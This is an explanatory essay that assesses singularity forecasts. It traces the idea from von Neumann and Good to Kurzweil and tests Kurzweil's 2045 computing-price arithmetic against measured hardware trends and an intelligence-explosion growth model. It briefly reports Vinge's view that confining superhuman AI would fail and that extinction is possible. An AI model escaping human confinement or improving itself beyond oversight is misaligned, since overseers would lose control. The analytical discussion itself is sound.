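# Self-Replicating Machines, Nanotechnology and Moore's Law: The Evidence for a Singularity of Abundance

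## The claim, its steps and its origins

The technological singularity, or the Singularity, is a predicted period in which superhuman machines change technology so fast that present forecasts cannot extend beyond it. The word's current meaning comes largely from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called it a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said its essence was the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence.

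Some futurists also predict abundance, a state in which goods are so cheap that material want ends (some writers call it post-scarcity). They expect ever cheaper computing to produce superhuman machines that build copies of themselves. Manufacturing at the scale of atoms would then bring abundance, and people would merge with the machines by about the middle of this century. Many who hope for this future are transhumanists, who believe that people should use technology to go beyond present human biological limits. Since that is a view about what people should do, someone can hold it and still doubt every forecast about machines.

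The standard criticism is that the dates depend on Moore's Law continuing indefinitely. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors, or electronic switches, on a chip doubles about every two years. More transistors on a chip have generally meant more calculation for the money. The "law" describes what one industry has achieved, and no physical principle guarantees the next doubling. The criticism is therefore reasonable, but it directly affects only one part of the claim.

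### Four steps, and which need which

Laid out as a chain, the claim runs:

1. Computing becomes cheap enough for superhuman machines.
2. Those machines improve their own designs and make copies of themselves.
3. Molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products by machines that place atoms or molecules where a design calls for them, makes the copying fast and cheap.
4. Abundance follows within decades, and so does merger, the joining of human minds with machine intelligence through implants or microscopic robots in the brain.

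Cheap computing matters because most versions of the claim need hardware at least comparable to the brain, but they also need the right software. Vinge thought developing that software would probably involve many false starts, in which case superhuman machines would arrive only after hardware had gone well past the brain's power. The relevant measure of hardware progress is price-performance, the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys, adjusted for inflation. Specialised chips can raise it without smaller transistors, and better algorithms get more out of existing chips, so AI could keep improving after transistors stopped shrinking.

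Self-improvement and self-copying are different processes, though they can look like one step. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI designs better AI, so that progress in AI speeds up sharply. Its products are programs and chip designs. A self-replicating machine is a machine or system of machines that can make a working physical copy of itself from materials that people supply or that it finds. Either process could happen alone, since a highly intelligent program might always depend on data centres that people build and power, and a bacterium copies itself without intelligence.

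Molecular manufacturing would speed up self-replication but is not strictly necessary for it. Ordinary robots and factories could in principle build more robots and factories from steel, motors and machine tools, a process called an industrial explosion. This would still be possible if the chemistry of atom-by-atom construction proved unworkable, though it might be slower.

Abundance depends on more of the chain than any other step does, because goods are physical and something has to build them, however good the ideas are. Vinge still allowed for a partial outcome. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also described how the Singularity might not happen if engineers could not automate the growing complexity of chip design and hardware improvement levelled off in the early 2000s. People would then live with very powerful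 machines that never "wake up". He thought they would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

The merger of humans and machines is the step least connected to the others. It depends on surgery, electrodes and knowledge of the brain, none of which a self-replicating factory would provide. Vinge placed merger at the start of the sequence rather than the end, listing close human-computer interfaces among the routes to superhuman intelligence. He suspected that enhancing people would be easier than building a mind from nothing.

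Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps had a 70 percent chance of happening by a given date, provided the ones before it had happened. The chance of all four happening would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. Someone who finds every step likely can therefore still be wrong to expect the end result. The alternative routes raise the chance of reaching it, since a failure in nanotechnology or transistor scaling need not break the chain.

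### What each writer added

Histories of the idea usually begin with John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found computer science. The evidence is one sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article by a close friend. Ulam recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence follows von Neumann's remark that humanity might one day lose interest in science, and it does not mention intelligent machines. Vinge noticed this too, and judged that von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress. The article also describes von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata and organisms, but does not link it to the singularity remark.

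I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, introduced machines to the argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably then match a human baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development of science to follow, far faster than any before it, and guessed that the date would be 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a limit, though he thought the odds were against it. He also expected problems alongside the abundance, because the end of disease would cause overpopulation and efficient robots would cause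 unemployment.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

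Good's argument is hard to fault as far as it goes, but it leaves out how difficult each round of improvement is. Progress speeds up if each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier to find, but it slows down if the difficulty grows faster than the machines' intelligence, even though each machine still designs a better successor. Good's premises allow either outcome and don't determine whether a round takes a week or a decade. They also don't depend on atomic manufacturing or on transistors continuing to shrink.

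Eric Drexler, an American engineer, brought nanotechnology into the claim. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularised the assembler, a proposed molecular machine that would build things, including other assemblers, by placing atoms to specification. Vinge reported that Drexler also expected superhuman intelligence in the near future, and that Drexler argued people could confine it with rules or physical barriers and use its results safely, but Vinge thought confinement would fail.

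Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied the method for dating the singularity. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated the computing power of the human brain and extended the historical curve of computer hardware to see when it would reach that level. He also imagined people moving their minds into machines, an early and extreme form of merger. Vinge relied on Moravec's curve for his own forecast, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge himself added the idea of a horizon, meaning that a mind can't forecast what much greater minds will do. He considered the physical extinction of the human race a possible outcome and did not predict abundance.

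The inventor Ray Kurzweil combined these ideas. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) traces a path from the falling price of computing through self-improving AI and nanotechnology to material abundance and robots in the bloodstream that link brains to computers. It predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates. Of the six, Kurzweil most clearly endorses every step. Objections to his version, especially the one about Moore's Law, often don't apply to Good's, which depends on far fewer assumptions.

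### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Writers on the subject use "exponential" for almost any fast growth, though the word has a stricter meaning in mathematics. Vinge himself wrote of "an exponential runaway".

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes an example from Drexler that shows the difference. Drexler imagined a replicator of about a billion atoms that handles a million atoms a second, and so copies itself in a thousand seconds. The arithmetic is sound whether or not anyone can build such a machine. One replicator working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours, which is linear growth. If every copy also makes copies, the population doubles every thousand seconds and reaches 2<sup>36</sup>, or about 69 billion, in the same ten hours.

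A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. At a continuous growth rate *g*, this doubling time is 0.69 divided by *g*, so something that grows at 7 percent a year doubles about every ten years. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity rises. In the simplest case the rate is proportional to the quantity, which gives d*x*/d*t* = *kx*² and the solution *x* = 1/(*k*(*T* − *t*)), where *k* is a positive constant and *T* is a fixed date. As the time *t* approaches *T*, the denominator approaches zero and *x* grows without limit.

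In the table all three quantities start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.99 | 3.97 | 200 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | no value |
| 100 | 11 | 1,024 | no value |

For the first ten years, an observer would struggle to tell the exponential and hyperbolic curves apart. After that, the hyperbolic quantity doubles in 5 years, then in 2.5, then in 1.25. Infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years, because 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on adds up to 20. The formula gives no value at the 20-year mark, and this is the mathematical singularity. The exponential quantity takes ten years for every doubling, so it has a finite value on every date. Shrinking doubling times don't always produce a singularity. If they were 10, 5, 3.3 and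 2.5 years (10 divided by 1, 2, 3 and 4, and so on), their sum would grow without limit and there would be no final date.

The best-known hyperbolic forecast was for November 2026. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, recounts that they had fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates of world population. Population was then doubling about every 30 years. On their curve the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by late 2025, and population would become infinite on the date in the title. There was some logic behind the curve. Bacteria with unlimited food double at a steady pace. The paper's point, as Hart (2026) explains it in *News just in*, is that people have the advantage of being able to think. If more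 people means more inventions, and more inventions let the population grow faster, then growth speeds up as the population rises and the curve approaches a hyperbola.

According to Shendruk, the formula matched the real figures until the 1990s and then failed. The exact day was meant as a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the doomsday at all, since his discussion proposed that social, biological or ecological limits would hold population in check. Either way, fitting the data for three decades after publication did not make the formula's forecast reliable. Populations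 cannot be infinite, so any such equation must stop being accurate before it reaches its singularity.

Moore's Law is exponential, so it contains no singularity however far it is extended. Anyone who derives a date from it has to choose a threshold, such as the computing power of a brain, and find when the curve crosses it. Good's loop could in principle be hyperbolic, because its output (better AI) raises the rate of improvement. Vinge's Singularity is a limit on what people can foresee, so it requires neither curve. The word has since come to be used even more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the Singularity was already under way and described it as one long exponential with no single tipping point.

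### Possibility and timing

In August 1992 the computer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. According to Vinge, the participants generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological hardware but disagreed about how much hardware a mind would need. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others suspected they fell short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, computers would close the smaller gap in about 20 years, in 2012, and the larger one in about 66 years, in 2058. Even if the doubling continued, uncertainty about the brain's computing power could therefore shift the predicted date by almost half a century.

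Showing that a technology is possible takes different evidence from showing when it will arrive. A working example is the best proof that something can exist. Bacteria show that molecular systems can copy themselves, but not when engineers will be able to build systems that do the same. Design calculations offer weaker support, because a design can obey every known physical law even if nobody is able to build it. Laboratory experiments and clinical trials show what people can do now, usually on a small scale and under favourable conditions.

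Predicting when a singularity would occur requires measurements of how quickly technology improves and production grows. These include the price history of computing, industrial statistics on how long factories take to produce their own worth in equipment, and economic data on how quickly past inventions raised output. Growth models combine such figures into a forecast, which depends on every assumption about which feedback loops are strong and which tasks delay the others. The record of earlier predictions is evidence about the forecasters and their methods. Good's guess of 1978 was wrong, which is a reason to distrust the way he arrived at dates, but it doesn't suggest that an ultraintelligent machine is impossible.

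## How the price of computing became a date, and whether the trend can last

Kurzweil carried Moravec's method of dating machine intelligence further than anyone else and published his arithmetic. The multiplication is correct, but the 2045 date requires computing to get cheaper more than twice as fast as it has over the past two decades, a much stronger assumption than Moore's Law continuing.

### The law of accelerating returns

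In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) compared the price-performance of 49 calculators and computers, going back to the electromechanical machines that tabulated the 1890 US census. He plotted their calculations per second per $1,000 on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on this scale, but the points curved upwards because growth was speeding up. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the end of the century.

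Kurzweil's explanation is a feedback loop. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so each improvement makes the next one easier, and as computers become more useful, people spend more on improving them. The essay turns this into a small model. The power of computers is proportional to *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build them, and *W* grows in proportion to the amount of computing in use. With constant spending this gives d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending *N* also grows exponentially, the equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *kNW*, and the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth, and fitted the following formula to the twentieth-century machines:

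log<sub>10</sub>(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4<sup>(year − 1900)/100</sup> − 11

The table gives the formula's values for several years, with the doubling time that its slope implies.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 11 months |
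| 2045 | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 8 months |

Every value is finite, so even this curve has no mathematical singularity. Much of the forecast depends on the doubling time getting shorter. If it had stayed where the formula puts it in 2000, the curve would reach only about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> in 2045, almost 6,000 times less than the formula gives.

Kurzweil also addressed the objection that no technology improves forever. He agreed that each one follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. In his account, Moore's Law describes only the fifth technology in the series, integrated circuits, which followed electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected Moore's Law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, and a sixth technology to take over.

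### How Kurzweil arrived at 2029 and 2045

The calculation starts with the brain's computing capacity, which the 2001 essay put at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used 10<sup>16</sup>, the estimated rate needed to reproduce what each brain region does. Simulating the detailed behaviour of every neuron would take about 10<sup>19</sup>. Multiplying 10<sup>16</sup> by a world population rounded up to ten billion gives 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second for all human brains combined.

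In the book, Kurzweil predicted that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computation. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would perform 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second, the same as all human brains. He did not count this as the Singularity because it would not yet be a profound expansion of intelligence. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second. A trillion dollars would then buy 10<sup>35</sup>, a billion times the capacity of all human brains, so he set the date of the Singularity at 2045.

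The weak point is the jump from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> between 2032 and 2045, which requires 30 doublings, or one about every five months. But in a Q&A that accompanied the book, Kurzweil put the doubling time of information technology at about a year. At that rate, computing would grow about 8,000-fold in 13 years, not the billionfold required. He also estimated there that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a thousand brains in 2030, or 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second, which is a hundred times the book's figure for the early 2030s. Even from that higher number, reaching 10<sup>26</sup> by 2045 would take a doubling every eight months. The 2001 formula doesn't reach 10<sup>26</sup> until about 2049.

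The choice of a billion is also hard to explain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a step-by-step reconstruction of the argument, notes that it is unclear why machines equal to all of humanity would leave the world much as it was in the early 2030s, while machines a billion times more powerful would transform it. A billion might make sense for setting the latest date by which something disruptive should have happened. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay written for the book's twentieth anniversary, also finds no reason to prefer a billion to a million or a trillion. If computing doubles every eight months, the choice matters fairly little, because a factor of a thousand is ten doublings, or less than seven years. Kurzweil could treat large errors in the brain estimate as unimportant for the same reason. But if computing doubles every two years, a factor of a thousand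 moves the date by 20 years.

The 2029 date for human-level AI depends on forecasts for both hardware and software. Kurzweil expected the hardware first, with computing power equal to one human brain's available for $1,000 by 2020. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. He argued that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that working models of all the brain's regions would follow by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts observes that he never converts this progress into years or compares it with the progress of hardware, so his argument does not establish that the software would be ready on time. The most capable AI systems were instead developed by training large neural networks on text and other data, with little help from brain scans.

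### What a thousand dollars bought

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil extended the chart to 2023. After inflation, a dollar then bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. That is roughly 13.5 doublings in 18 years, which matches the book's doubling time of about sixteen months. The last machine on the chart is Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip that performs about 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10<sup>14</sup> per $1,000.

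That is an enormous improvement, but it is about 80 times less than the 2001 formula predicts for the same year. Part of the gap comes from the starting point, since the formula was already about four times too high in 2005. The rest arose because growth did not accelerate as the formula predicted. Between 2005 and 2023, computing per dollar doubled every sixteen months on average, instead of every twelve. Inflation since 2001 accounts for less than a factor of two. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy one brain's worth of computing by 2020, but it still did not in 2023.

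Reports of the chart's total gain differ by a factor of almost four because the larger figure is based on a later chip than the one on the printed chart. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil described a rise from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to 135 billion, and called it a 75-quadrillionfold increase, but those numbers give 19 quadrillion. The New Republic's review of the book, *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, gives 20 quadrillion, as does Bessemer Venture Partners' interview *AI escape velocity*. In his 2024 TED talk, transcribed on The Singju Post, Kurzweil added a newer Nvidia chip that performs half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, which raises the total to about 71 quadrillion.

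Getting from 1.35 × 10<sup>14</sup> in 2023 to 10<sup>26</sup> in 2045 would take about 39 doublings, or one every seven months. Doubling every two years, the usual pace of Moore's Law, would bring $1,000 of computing to only about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> by 2045, short by a factor of about 360 million.

Other researchers have measured the cost of computing independently. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, found that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014. This must be a continuous rate, which means the cost halved every 1.3 years. If the cost had actually fallen by 53 percent each year, it would have dropped by a factor of 10<sup>24</sup> over the period, far more than Nordhaus's own chart shows. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports a slower estimate from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who found a tenfold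 improvement every 5.6 years.

For current AI hardware, the best series comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales and prices. It covers 24 AI chips, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with, so using shorter numbers doesn't by itself raise a chip's measured performance. By the end of 2025, the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> of these bit-operations per second. That equals about 1.75 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second per $1,000 in 8-bit calculations, a common format for running AI models, which is close to Kurzweil's figure for the best machine of 2023.

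Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The prices also include Nvidia's high profit margin, so competition could make computing cheaper without any advance in engineering. In an older series from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, performance per dollar for chips of this kind doubled every 2.1 years.

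The next table starts from Kurzweil's 2023 figure and extends each rate without change.

| Rate | Doubling time | Calculations per second per $1,000 in 2045 | Reaches 10<sup>26</sup> in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for the 2045 date | 7 months | 10<sup>26</sup> | 2045 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 to 2023 | 16 months | 10<sup>19</sup> | 2075 |
| Nordhaus, 1940 to 2014 | 16 months | 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 2075 |
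| Sandberg and Bostrom | 1.7 years | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2090 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years | 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 2090 |
| Moore's Law pace | 2 years | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 2100 |

None of the measured rates comes within a factor of a million of the target. *Halfway to the Singularity* forecasts less progress than any of them would produce. It puts the maximum for 2045 at 10<sup>19</sup> and considers 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> much more likely, which would require progress to slow to one doubling every three and a half years or longer. That seems too pessimistic unless something stops the trend, but the table shows that the 2045 target is missed either way.

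### Why transistor scaling slowed

Shrinking transistors used to let engineers fit more of them on a chip and switch each one faster without making the chip hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. A switching transistor uses power in proportion to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is how often it switches each second. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4 and lower the voltage by the same factor, capacitance also falls by a factor of 1.4 and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often, so it uses half as much power. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

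This arrangement, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s because transistors leak a little current even when switched off. To run at a lower voltage, a transistor must also turn on at a lower voltage, and each reduction of 60 to 100 millivolts in that threshold makes the leakage about ten times larger. Supply voltages therefore stopped falling at around one volt. If engineers shrink transistors by the same amount at a fixed voltage and still raise the speed, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the heat per square millimetre doubles. Chipmakers responded by holding clock speeds at a few billion cycles per second and using the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which only helps with work that a program can divide among them.

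Printing the patterns has become harder too. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre), which they make by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin. The newest machines that print with this light cost well over $300 million each, and a leading-edge factory costs $20 billion or more. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to make the most advanced chips in volume.

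TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, began volume production of its 2-nanometre process at the end of 2025. The name no longer refers to the size of anything on the chip. The industry's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems has given a spacing of about 45 nanometres between transistor gates for this generation, and about 20 nanometres between the finest wires. In the new transistors, the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current, which limits leakage. In April 2025 TSMC scheduled a variant called A16 for the second half of 2026 and a full successor, A14, for 2028. It expected A14 to fit a little over 20 percent more logic into the same area than the 2-nanometre process. At the old pace of Moore's Law, three years would bring an increase of about 180 percent. Scaling has slowed a great deal, but the industry still plans to continue it. The Belgian research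 centre imec has a roadmap that runs well into the 2030s and relies increasingly on stacking one transistor on top of another.

The doublings continued, but they took more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues estimated research effort by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Transistor density had grown at about 35 percent a year since the early 1970s, but by 2014 sustaining that rate took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had fallen by almost 7 percent a year, which halves it about every decade.

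This counts against the law of accelerating returns. In Kurzweil's model, knowledge grows faster when people put more resources into it, but here an 18-fold increase in effort produced the same growth rate as before. Transistor density is a narrower measure than price-performance, so a gain elsewhere in computer design could partly reconcile the model with the data. Still, the model has no term for problems getting harder, as they did in the case economists have measured best. The finding doesn't show that progress must stop. If the trend continued, keeping up the old rate until 2045 would take roughly eight times the research effort of 2014, and AI may be able to supply some of that effort.

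### The charge of indefinite extrapolation

The best-known version of the standard criticism is in *Singular Simplicity*, by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008). Nordmann argued that Moore's Law had predicted the chip industry's progress so well partly because the industry had adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums keeping to it. He added that engineers had never denied that the law would meet physical limits, "whereas singularitarians happily extrapolate the law indefinitely into the future". Singularitarians also assumed, he wrote, that nanotechnology would extend the law, while the industry was nervously wondering whether it could.

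This description isn't quite fair to Kurzweil, whose 2001 essay set an end date for Moore's Law. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) read Kurzweil more carefully in *The Singularity Is Far*. He accepted that Kurzweil knows every exponential curve eventually flattens, but objected to the expectation that present trends will continue "pretty much unabated until they hit fundamental physical limits". This is a stronger objection, because cost, war, lack of demand or a run of hard problems can end a trend long before it reaches those limits.

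Nordmann's other complaint, that believers take the curve for chips and apply it to biology, nanotechnology and the study of the mind, has held up better. One example was the "lab on a chip", which can make many more measurements from a single drop of blood. Faster measurement does not by itself produce better diagnosis, since doctors already have more data than they can make good use of and lack the understanding of disease to interpret it. The price of computing is good evidence about computing, but Kurzweil needs a separate argument for each of the other fields.

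Four transitions in a century support the claim that a new computing technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits. But four is a small sample, and Kurzweil's prediction about the fifth was only partly right. In 2001 he expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to replace flat chips during the 2010s. The largest gains came instead from specialised processors, which are still silicon integrated circuits.

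Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, explains where those gains came from. Adding two 8-bit numbers takes 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on a 45-nanometre chip, but when a general-purpose processor multiplies matrices, the main work of a neural network, it spends most of its energy on control and on moving data in and out of memory. Google's TPU passes the numbers through a grid of 256 by 256 simple arithmetic units and uses each number more than a hundred times per fetch, which cuts the energy overhead per calculation more than tenfold. This supports Kurzweil's point that computing can get cheaper after transistor scaling slows. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 of 2016, equivalent to a doubling every 1.7 years. But designers can remove the overhead only once, so later gains have to come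 from the arithmetic, the memory or the manufacturing process.

Manufacturers have also begun to stack layers of silicon, mostly in memory chips that sit close to the processor. Stacking shortens the distance data travels, which saves time and energy. It lowers the price less, because two stacked layers cost about as much to make as two separate ones. Each layer also adds heat, but the surface through which it escapes stays the same size. Memory is already falling behind, as Epoch AI found that the speed of AI hardware doubled every 2.3 years, while its memory capacity and the rate at which it moves data doubled only about every four.

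Kurzweil also argues that physical limits are very far away. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. Reaching that limit would mean turning the whole computer into energy, which, as Kurzweil notes, is essentially what happens in a thermonuclear explosion. Kurzweil thinks 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second is possible without much heat. Both figures are far higher than a forecast for 2045 requires of a kilogram of matter.

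Energy is a closer limit. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules of heat. The machines that Kurzweil expects industry to build in 2045 would perform 10<sup>35</sup> calculations per second. If each calculation erased a single bit, they would need about 290 trillion watts, some 15 times humanity's current rate of energy use from all sources. At the efficiency of Nvidia's H100 chip, they would need about 200,000 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Kurzweil's answer is reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits and so can in principle use much less energy, but nobody has built a competitive computer that way. The distance to the ultimate limits is therefore a poor guide to what industry can build in two decades.

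The last reply is that companies can buy more chips even if chips stop getting cheaper. Quarterly spending on AI chips has already risen 16-fold, from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. Performance per dollar grew 2.5-fold in the same period, so the computing that companies bought each quarter grew about 40-fold, mostly because of higher spending.

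Spending can't keep growing at that rate for long. It doubled about every eight months, and if that continued, it would exceed the world's economic output in about six years. No budget could make the 2045 calculation work either. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every sixteen months, buying 10<sup>35</sup> calculations per second in 2045 would cost about $8 × 10<sup>18</sup>, or some 70,000 times the world's present annual output.

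### Which forecasts need the trend

Kurzweil's 2045 date depends on both the trend and a sharp acceleration. His 2024 book keeps the date but describes the event differently, as people extending their minds "many millions-fold" by connecting them to computers. That may happen by 2045, but the old calculation no longer supports that date.

The 2029 date depends much less on cheap chips. At the average price of late 2025, one brain's worth of computing on Kurzweil's estimate cost about $57,000 in AI chips, far more than the promised $1,000 but a trivial sum for a company building AI. A supercomputer, Japan's K computer, had already passed that level, 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, in 2011. Human-level AI did not follow, so what was missing by then was software, or the computing needed to develop it. Developing a system takes far more computing than running it. A brain that performs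 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second performs about 10<sup>25</sup> in thirty years, and by 2023 developers were using about that many to train a single large language model. Cheaper computing still helps because it allows bigger training runs and more experiments, but so do larger budgets and better algorithms, neither of which depends on transistors.

Vinge also based his forecast on the hardware trend, but allowed for delays in software. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in a comment on Aaronson's post, arguing that Moore's Law can't be used to predict when AI will arrive, because AI depends on research breakthroughs that nobody can schedule. He also directed this argument at sceptics such as Aaronson, who had guessed that human-level AI was centuries or even millennia away. Yudkowsky replied that not knowing how to build something is no evidence that it will take a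 long time.

Good's account of an intelligence explosion includes no trend in computing hardware. An industrial explosion depends mainly on how long a factory takes to produce equipment worth as much as itself, and on how much energy it uses. Cheaper chips would make the robots in such a factory better at their work but would do little to lower the price of their steel and motors.

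## Models of AI that improves AI

Good's intelligence explosion doesn't need faster chips, because better software gets more work out of existing ones. Suppose a data centre can run a million AI researchers, and they halve the computing power each one uses. The data centre can then run two million, who start looking for the next saving. Whether they find it sooner depends on how much harder it is to find, which Good left out of his argument.

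The workforce of AI researchers could be very large from the start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough computing to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (word fragments) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

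### The equation

Chan and colleagues take their model from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−*b*</sup> × *E*<sup>*l*</sup>

*A* is the capability of AI and *E* is research effort. The exponent *b* measures how much harder ideas become to find as *A* rises, and *l* measures the return to more effort. If *l* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but *l* is lower if they duplicate each other's work. If *b* is 1 and a fixed number of people do all the research, *A* grows linearly.

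Full automation makes *E* depend on *A*. If *A* measures how efficiently AI runs on a given set of chips, doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting this into the equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*<sup>1+*l*−*b*</sup>, where *c* = *k*<sup>*l*</sup>

Dividing by *A* gives a growth rate of *cA*<sup>*l*−*b*</sup>. When *l* is greater than *b*, this rate rises as AI improves. When the two are equal, the rate stays at *c* and growth is exponential. When *l* is less than *b*, *A* keeps rising but its growth rate falls.

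In the first case, with *p* = *l* − *b* and a starting value of *A* = 1, the solution is *A* = (1 − *pct*)<sup>−1/*p*</sup>. If *p* is positive, the bracket shrinks to zero at *t* = 1/(*pc*), the date of the singularity, and *A* passes every finite value before then. The table gives one example of each case, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 1 per year, so that all three start with the same growth rate.

| Years | *l* = 1.5 | *l* = 1 | *l* = 0.5 |
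|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 1.9 | 400 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 2 | no value | 7.4 | 4 |
| 10 | no value | 22,000 | 36 |

In the last column, the growth rate has halved after two years and is down to a sixth of its starting value after ten.

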